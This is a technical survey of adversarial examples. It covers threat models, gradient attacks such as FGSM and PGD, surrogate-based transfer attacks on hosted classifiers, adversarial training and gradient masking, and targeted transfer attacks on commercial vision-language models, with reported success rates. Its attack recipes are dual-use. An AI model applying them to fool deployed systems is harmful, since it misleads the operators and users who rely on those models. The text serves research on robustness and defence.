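# Black-box, physical and natural adversarial examples, and the defences each has shaped

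## What an adversarial example is and how a threat model is stated

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or programs into malicious and benign. An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to cause a model error that a person would not make. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with an added pattern too faint for a person to see. An image classifier recognised the panda in the original photograph but labelled the altered one a gibbon, with high confidence.

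Adversarial examples predate deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early instances to 1988 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that by 2004 researchers had found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently developed white-box attacks, which use a model's parameters and gradients to search for such inputs. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that deep neural networks for images had the same weakness.

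Few people who want to fool a deployed system have that kind of access. Some can only send it inputs and read its outputs, and some cannot query it and must work on a model of their own. Others must show their input to a camera, which blurs it and captures it from an angle they did not choose. Some inputs fool models although nobody altered them, which is why the definition above includes the words "or chosen". The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which someone must have designed the input to cause the mistake.

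### The classifier, its loss and the budget

A classifier takes an image as a list $x$ of pixel values. The model computes a score for every class and converts the scores into confidences, positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the highest confidence is the predicted label, $C(x)$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how badly the model does on $x$ when the true label is $y$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the true class. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

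An attacker instead holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to increase the loss. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states the two possible aims as conditions on the altered input $x^{adv}$. An untargeted attack succeeds when $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, that is, when the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only when $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, a class the attacker chose in advance.

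Either condition is trivial to meet if the attacker may change anything, since swapping the photograph of a cat for one of a dog would count. Most work therefore adds a limit, $\lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$, and calls ε the perturbation budget. The norm decides what the budget means:

- Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each single pixel value. Digital images usually store each value in 256 levels, so ε = 8/255 (with values scaled to run from 0 to 1) lets every value move by up to 8 levels.
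- Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares. The attacker can spend it all on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

The two differ greatly in practice. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 12.2.

The limit assumes that a change within the budget never alters what the picture shows, but this assumption can fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could reach 70% against a competent attacker. A budget is therefore partly a claim about human perception, and its numerical value means very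 little without the norm and scale.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already relies on, computes it cheaply. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for an attack in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

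$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. If the loss is locally linear, this is the best possible move under an ℓ∞ budget, because the limit applies to each value separately and moving each one as far as allowed increases the loss most. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the best move for a locally linear loss is along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.) On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one such step at ε = 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%.

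Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride α and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π is the projection, which returns a pixel value to the limit whenever a step moves it more than ε from its value in the original image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that took seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 levels and a random starting point within that budget. A targeted attack uses the same procedure but reduces the loss computed for the class the attacker wants.

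The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and in theory PGD could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

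### Why tiny changes add up: a linear example

Suppose a linear model computes a single score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, where every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

A change δ moves the score by $w^\top \delta$. To make this as large as possible, the attacker gives each entry of δ the sign of its weight, and all the terms then push the same way:

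$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

Now let a coin toss decide each sign. The changes are exactly as large, but the terms mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.012$$

The worst-case change in the score is about 388 times the size of a typical random one, and 388 is the square root of the number of inputs. If the score is the log-odds of a class to which the model assigns 90% probability, the worst-case change lowers that probability to about 7%, while a typical random change shifts it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

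The linear argument explains why an image can look unchanged and still produce a very different score. The eye judges the size of the change at each pixel, while the model adds up the changes across all of them. The argument also explains why random noise fails both as a test of robustness and as a defence. A model that withstands random changes may have no resistance to deliberately chosen ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of ±ε, it still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples. They also tested a logistic regression that told threes from sevens, a model for which the linear argument is exact, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

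How fast the worst-case shift grows with image size depends on how the weights scale. The example holds the weights at 0.001, so the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If the ℓ2 length of the weights stays fixed instead, each weight shrinks as inputs are added, and the shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs.

The example is incomplete because deep networks are not linear. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed exactly where a straight line through the input space passes from one region to the next. They followed the line from an image to its gradient-sign counterpart, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These lines crossed many regions, typically more than lines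 in random directions did, whereas the linear explanation in its strict form would put both ends in the same region. Along the lines, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false, which seems right for its strict form. It is less clear that this also refutes the argument that many small aligned changes add up to a large effect. A one-step attack needs the loss to be higher at the end of the step than at the start, which can happen even if the slope varies a great deal along the way. The results of Mądry and colleagues fit a middle position. At small budgets, they found that the loss was often close enough to linear for a single step to land near what PGD finds. At larger budgets, the two results were less alike, and some successful perturbations even pointed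 against the initial gradient. The linear example therefore explains fairly well how imperceptible changes can matter, but it is a poor guide to the worst change for a particular deep network and does not apply to inputs that no one has perturbed.

### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what that attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. An attack must also stay within the threat model of the defence it claims to break. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack whose changes exceed that ℓ2 limit may be well worth publishing, but it does not disprove that claim.

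An attacker often wants a specific kind of error. A malware author wants a classifier to label malicious programs as benign and has no use for benign programs labelled as malicious.

Some threat models permit changes that an ε-limit would rule out. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes cases by how much freedom the attacker has and by who picks the starting point. In the strictest case, the attacker is given an image from the data and may change it only imperceptibly. With more freedom, the attacker is still given the image but may change it in any way that preserves its content. With still more freedom, the attacker may submit any input that has the required content, such as any picture of a cat. Spammers have this last kind of freedom because they write their own emails instead of making imperceptible edits to ones they are given.

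Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets are a highly limited description of real threats. They defend using them for their precision, and because they think a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. The second reason is a judgement they do not support with an experiment, and much of the case for training models to resist small perturbations depends on it.

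The usual scale for an attacker's knowledge runs from white-box to black-box. A black-box attack uses at most the model's answers to queries. NIST puts a grey-box range in between, which includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a fourth level, no-box, for an attacker with no access to the model. The same paper notes that white-box evaluation is the most common, because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

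Another, older reason is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that tells designers to assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep a key secret but should not count on hiding the method. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning by setting two conditions on any secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Fresh randomness at each prediction meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

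A defence should therefore be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands the black-box ones, but a model that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box one. In practice nobody can run every white-box attack, and a defence can defeat the gradient-based ones through gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors.

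### Four axes of black-box access

The term "black-box" covers attackers in very different positions. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them along four axes.

**Interactive queries.** An attacker may be able to test inputs on the target and adjust them, or may have to submit the final input without testing it. A malware author who cannot run the victim's scanner cannot query it at all, while someone who owns a device with an encrypted model on it can query that model without limit. Most online services allow some queries, but the attacker faces rate limits, fees and the risk of being noticed.

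A service may return only the predicted label, as when a face-matching tool reports match or no match. It may instead return confidences for the few most likely classes, or for all of them.

The **quality of the attacker's data** depends on how much its images and labels overlap with those in the target model's training data. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete.

The survey describes the quantity of that data only by whether the attacker has enough to train a useful model. It sets no fixed threshold because what is useful depends on the task.

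Pretrained models complicate the last two axes. If an attacker downloads a model trained on data similar to the target's, the attacker benefits from that data without having any of the images. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by the data used to train the downloaded model.

Crossing the axes gives a grid of 24 cells, and 12 of them contain no published attack that the survey could find. No attack assumes plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, which is probably the most common situation, given how many images anyone can collect from the internet. Only one attack was designed for services that return the top few confidences, though commercial services often do this. Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack for this setting, but an existing attack that used only labels still usually beat it. An attacker who sees more should never do worse, so the result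 reflects where researchers have put their effort. Published success rates are therefore not a reliable ranking of how dangerous each kind of access is.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they come. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

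$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, in which PGD holds the parameters fixed and looks for the perturbation δ that most raises the loss on a given training image. The outer minimisation then trains the model by holding δ fixed and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image under its correct label. The two steps alternate throughout training, and PGD has to find new perturbations each time because the model has changed. With seven inner steps, the method needs about eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one.

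In the linear case, the inner problem requires no search because the worst perturbation lowers the correct answer's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4.7 in the example above. Training then subtracts this amount from the correct answer's score on every example before computing the loss.

With deep networks, the quality of the inner search matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean images and images altered by a single gradient-sign step, which cut the error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, this training works only against the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces and gives the network no resistance to PGD. They also found that network size matters, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

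The usual yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both qualifiers are needed, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for a single CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 show:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
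| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it. A lower limit requires a proof, which a certified defence provides by showing that no attack within a stated set changes the answer on a given input. Some studies instead report the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, averaged over the test images.

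### The families of attack

| Family | What the attacker sees | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A surrogate model, in full; often nothing from the target | The input's values, within a budget |
| Score-based | The target's confidence scores, for all classes or the top few | The input's values, within a budget |
| Decision-based | The target's predicted label only | The input's values; the attacker often starts from a large change that already works and shrinks it |
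| Physical | Anything from the full parameters to nothing but a surrogate | A real object or its surroundings, for example with stickers or a printed pattern; the attacker has no direct control over pixels |
| Natural | Answers from one or more models, as a means of selecting images | Nothing; someone picks unaltered images that models get wrong |

An attack can fit more than one row, because "physical" describes the channel through which the input reaches the model and "black-box" describes the attacker's knowledge. Someone who computes a sticker pattern on a surrogate model and puts it on a road sign has carried out both a physical attack and a transfer attack. If they had used the target's own gradients, the attack would have been physical and white-box. Natural adversarial examples fit the scheme least well, because they have no perturbation and hence no ε for a defender to train against.

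## Transfer attacks: fooling a model through a copy or a relative

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose gradients are fully available, and then submits the finished example to the target model. The attack succeeds if the target gets it wrong too. In a query attack, the attacker sends an altered image to the target itself, reads the answer, adjusts the image and sends it again, often thousands of times.

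The distinction between transfer and query-based attacks is less clear when an attacker has no suitable surrogate and trains one on the target's outputs. This takes queries, but the attacker makes them all beforehand and can then attack any number of images without querying the target again. It counts as a transfer attack because the perturbations come from the surrogate's gradients.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

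Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, devised the best-known procedure of this kind. Their attacker sees only the target's predicted label, knows nothing about its architecture or parameters, and has no large labelled dataset. Querying every possible input would reproduce the target exactly, but a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels can take $256^{784}$ forms. Random inputs did not help either: surrogates failed to learn from labelled Gaussian noise, probably because noise does not resemble the images the target normally handles. The procedure therefore starts from a few realistic images and works outwards:

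1. The attacker collects a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit, and picks an architecture that suits the task.
2. The attacker queries the target for the label of every image in the set and trains the surrogate on the results.
3. For each image, the attacker computes the surrogate's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel value. The row for the label that the target assigned gives the pixel changes to which the surrogate's output for that class is most sensitive.
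4. A step of size λ along the signs of that row produces a new synthetic image. Adding all the new images doubles the set, and the attacker returns to step 2.
5. After several rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the results to the target.

If $S_\rho$ is the set after ρ rounds and $C(x)$ is the target's label, the fourth step is

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(J(x)[C(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \big\}$$

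The aim is to query the target at inputs where the class outputs change quickly, because labels there give the most information about the location of the target's decision boundary.

The first test was against MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers online. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later the service returned a network with 94.97% accuracy. They then trained a surrogate over six rounds, starting with 150 other MNIST images. They used it to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits. They trained a second surrogate starting with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time.

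The attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google used logistic regressions as surrogates, each trained with 800 queries. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which may explain its higher error rate.

These results are weaker evidence about deployed products than the company names suggest. The researchers trained all three models through their own accounts on a public dataset, so they knew the task exactly but not the training method or the parameters. A budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, and is tolerable only because a dark digit on a light background stays legible under heavy noise. The rates also include digits that the models would have misclassified anyway, about 5% for MetaMind's model and 8% for the other two.

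A surrogate can be useful without being a good copy. At ε = 0.4, 61% to 76% of the examples made with convolutional surrogates fooled a digit classifier, compared with 43% to 54% of those made with surrogates that had no convolutional layers. On German traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from others with 71%. The attacker can also avoid doubling the number of queries every round. Papernot and colleagues later extended only a random sample of the images and periodically reversed the sign of λ, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of range. Queries to the Amazon model fell from 6,400 to 2,000, while the error rate fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%.

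Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then tested whether the surrogate has to be the same kind of model as the target. Adversarial digits computed on a logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Deep networks were the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. A vote among five different models was still wrong on up to 44.14% of the transferred examples.

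### What makes a perturbation transfer

An attack that runs for a long time on one surrogate tends to exploit that surrogate's peculiarities, much as a model trained for a long time on a small dataset memorises it. Most methods for improving transfer work by preventing this overfitting. Suya and colleagues sort these methods into families, four of which matter most here.

An attacker using an ensemble of surrogates averages the loss over several models and follows the gradient of that average. A perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one.

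Input augmentation applies the same idea to the image. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes, pads, crops or dims the image, so the final perturbation has to work on many versions of it.

Gradient stabilisation smooths the direction of the attack over time or across neighbouring pixels. The standard form is momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

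Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step t, and μ sets how much of the past gradients the attack retains. Directions that recur from step to step add up, while fluctuating ones cancel out.

**Feature-level losses** use an intermediate layer of the network instead of the class output, on the reasoning that different models are more alike in the features they extract than in how they combine them into a final answer. For example, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) matches groups of local features in the altered image to groups in a target image. It relaxes the matching wherever a group has no good counterpart, because a forced match would fit accidental similarities in the surrogate.

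Published rankings of these methods are less reliable than their number suggests. Evaluations usually give every attack the same number of iterations, although one attack's iterations can take far longer than another's. Running time matters to an attacker with a deadline, and Suya and colleagues found that when every attack gets the same running time instead, some can complete more iterations and succeed more often.

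Targeted adversarial examples are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues moved from digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes. Untargeted examples transferred easily between large networks, but targeted ones computed on a single surrogate almost never produced the intended label on another network. Optimising against an ensemble of surrogates was the first method to make a sizeable share of targeted examples produce the intended label on another network.

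Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack on a thousand-class model succeeds if the image ends up in any of the 999 wrong classes, so the perturbation found on the surrogate only has to move the image out of the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the surrogate's region for the chosen class overlaps the target model's region for that class at the point where the perturbed image lands.

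### Why models share their errors

One explanation is that models trained for the same task have correlated gradients. The linear example from the previous section shows how much correlation an attack would need. There, a worst-case perturbation shifted the score by 4.7. Suppose the attacker takes the signs from a surrogate whose weights agree in sign with the target's at a share $a$ of the inputs. The remaining inputs then push the wrong way, and the shift shrinks to

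$$(2a - 1) \times 4.7$$

At $a = 0.5$, the surrogate is no better than a coin toss. At 0.6, the shift is 0.94, which lowers a confidence of 90% to 78%. At 0.75, the surrogate is still wrong about a quarter of the signs, but the confidence falls to 46% and the label flips.

Papernot and colleagues looked for such agreement between their surrogates and a target network whose gradients they could inspect. They recorded the sign of each gradient entry in surrogate and target over the MNIST test images and ran a chi-square test for independence. The statistic lay between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. Agreement was strongest at the central pixels, where the digits are, and grew as the surrogates trained. The test rules out independence, but the statistic is a poor measure of transfer, because the architecture with the lowest value transferred best.

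Gradient correlation explains transfer less well in the larger networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models were nearly orthogonal, which in the linear example would mean that $a$ is close to one half and the attack fails. Yet the models' decision boundaries aligned well. A gradient at one point may be too local a measure of what two models have in common. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found nearly orthogonal gradients even within a single model, when they were computed on two overlapping crops of the same picture. The models were vision transformers, which cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so a small shift changes which pixels each patch contains.

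*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation for transfer. It proposes that images contain many patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by small changes. Classifiers use these fragile patterns, which people do not use, because training rewards anything that predicts the label. Two classifiers trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones, so a perturbation that reverses a shared pattern fools both.

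In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the labels in the new dataset look wrong. They then trained a fresh network on this dataset alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could have learned this only from the perturbations, unless the random relabelling had left some faint trace of the true class. A stricter version ruled this out by always shifting the label to the next class, so that the features a person sees in the picture would lead the network to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still about 44%.

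In the same work, Ilyas and colleagues built such a dataset with perturbations from one network and trained several other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from it were also the most vulnerable to transfer attacks from the original network. The theory predicts this correlation, though it was observed across only a handful of architectures.

Shared features do not account for every adversarial example. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network and, by design, did not transfer to others. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Models therefore seem to have errors of their own as well as shared ones. The reply strengthens the feature account as an explanation of transfer but weakens it as an explanation of adversarial examples in general.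 Shared features is the better supported of the two explanations, and correlated gradients are largely what one would expect if it were true, at least in small models.

### How transfer exposes gradient masking

A defence that masks gradients may make the model's outputs so flat around each training image that the gradient is close to zero, or so jagged that the gradient doesn't help an attacker. A white-box attack then fails, and the model looks robust. But a surrogate trained without the defence has ordinary gradients, and if its errors overlap with the target's, an attacker can use those gradients to find errors that the target's own gradients no longer reveal.

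Papernot and colleagues showed this on MNIST networks trained with fast gradient sign examples. They attacked each network with its own gradients and then through a surrogate:

| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Error rate, own gradients | Error rate, through surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

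The first two rows are the most revealing because a white-box attacker can use a surrogate too, so transfer should never do better than the best white-box attack. Where it clearly does, the white-box attack has missed errors, and the model is less robust than that attack's results suggested.

Defensive distillation failed in the same way. This defence trains a network on the softened confidences of another network, which reduces the gradients near the training images. Papernot and colleagues found that it stopped the fast gradient sign method when they computed the attack on the distilled network, but attacks computed on an undistilled surrogate succeeded at every setting of the defence they tried.

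They concluded that training against larger perturbations, as in the last two rows, does block the transfer attack. That holds for the attack they ran, but every number in the table comes from a single gradient step, and networks trained this way can still fail against PGD. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues passes the comparison, because the white-box attack fooled it more often than transfer did. Passing is only weak evidence, though, because transfer can also fail when the surrogate is a bad match. Query attacks are a useful second check because they need no gradients from the target.

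### Training on other models' adversarial examples

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why training against a one-step attack tends to cause gradient masking. The network can reduce its loss on the training attack either by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface near each image, so that following the gradient produces only weak adversarial examples. Distorting the surface is easier, and ordinary training finds that solution. The researchers revealed the distortion by taking a small random step before the gradient step, which moved the starting point out of the distorted region and restored much of the attack's strength.

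Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training perturbations on other networks, which the researchers had trained beforehand and then held fixed. The new network cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them. The method also takes less compute than PGD training, which mattered for networks as large as those used for ImageNet.

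Ensemble adversarial training made networks much more robust to the transfer attacks of the time, and one of these networks won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. Iterative white-box attacks still broke them, so the gain was specific to transfer attacks.

Stronger transfer attacks soon weakened even this protection. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018) combined the momentum update with ensembles of surrogates and showed that adversarially trained networks were vulnerable to the result. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) observed that defended networks rely on different image regions from ordinary ones, so a perturbation fitted exactly to the regions an ordinary surrogate uses will fail against them. Its attack averaged the gradient over slightly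 shifted copies of the image, which amounts to blurring the gradient, and fooled eight defences, including ensemble-trained networks, 82% of the time on average through transfer alone. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in a revised abstract that stronger black-box attacks had reduced their models' accuracy.

The fixed networks generated simple attacks, so the training taught the new network to withstand only one-step perturbations from a few sources. This was a weakness because later attackers also used other kinds.

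Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) returned to the idea in *PubDef*, using stronger attacks in training and defending only against attackers who download public models and transfer examples from them. They trained the network on examples transferred from a few representative public models, then tested it on attacks from 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, the defended network kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best network with ordinary white-box adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 78%, compared with 80% for an undefended network.

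This trade-off is good for a defender whose attackers are limited to public models. The threat model doesn't cover attackers who can query the service and train a surrogate on its answers, as Papernot and colleagues did, or who obtain the network itself. Adversarial training against PGD reduces accuracy more but protects against a wider range of attackers. It also blocks transfer from undefended models almost completely, as Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10.

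### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text. In most designs, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, which a language model then processes. The encoders in commercial systems are secret, so attackers use good public ones as surrogates, especially those of the CLIP family, which were trained to match images with captions.

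The usual attack is targeted. The attacker takes a source image $x$ and a target image $x^{tar}$, and alters the first until public encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$ represent it like the second:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(x + \delta),\, f_m(x^{tar})\big)$$

If the attack transfers, a commercial model asked to describe the altered image will describe the target image instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that earlier attacks of this type mostly failed on commercial models and left perturbations that looked like uniform noise. At every step, they cropped a random region covering at least half of the altered image, enlarged it to full size and matched it to the target. This makes detail from the target accumulate in particular places.

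Their comparison of matching strategies gives direct evidence of overfitting to the surrogate. Matching whole images produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. Using a single surrogate instead of the ensemble cut success by about 40%.

Zhao and colleagues built on this attack. Since gradients from successive crops were nearly orthogonal, each step partly undid the previous one, so they averaged the gradient over K crops per step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean, the variance of the average is at most

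$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

When the deviations are nearly uncorrelated, averaging over ten crops removes about nine-tenths of the variance. In their tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, going back to a single crop lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 57%. Removing momentum made no clear difference, perhaps because the averaging had already done most of the smoothing.

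The table gives success rates by budget. For the two GPT-6 models at the smaller budgets, it shows the ranges that Zhao and colleagues report for the whole GPT-6 family.

| Target | Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Li and colleagues | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Li and colleagues | 1% | 5% | 29% |
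| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | at most 20% | 44–51% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Zhao and colleagues | at most 20% | 44–51% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | – | – | 97% |

There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. Each main experiment used 100 pairs of images, so a rate of 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Two other runs of the same setting on GPT-6 Astra gave 68% and 69%, which shows this variation. The definition of success is also fairly loose. A language model compares the description of the altered image with that of the target image, and any similarity score above 0.3 counts. When the description had to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target image, the rate at ε = 16/255 was 13% on GPT-4o, 20% on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The attackers also sent image files directly to the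 models, whereas an attack on a commercially available car has to work through a camera.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. The attack by Li and colleagues succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and 40% against GPT-6 Astra, but its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models judged the two sets of results, so small differences between them mean little. Step-by-step reasoning offers no obvious protection either. Li and colleagues recorded 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and suggest that such models reason only over text and share their vision components with the ordinary versions. Zhao and colleagues report that responses from o3, a later model that also reasons about images, sometimes mentioned odd artefacts in a picture but still described the attacker's target.

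A low success rate may reflect the attacker's choice of surrogates more than the target's robustness. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of encoders that divide images into patches of different sizes. Against Claude 3.7, a pair with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images and a pair with 14-pixel patches on 6%. Against GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, with 94% to the 32-pixel pair's 79%. Adding two surrogates of different types to their final ensemble raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%. The 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore reflect a poor match between encoders, so it is not a reliable measure of that model's robustness. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, also from 2026, attributes the weakness of direct transfer to the same gap between surrogate and target, and reports results on commercial models only for ensembles combined with varied inputs.

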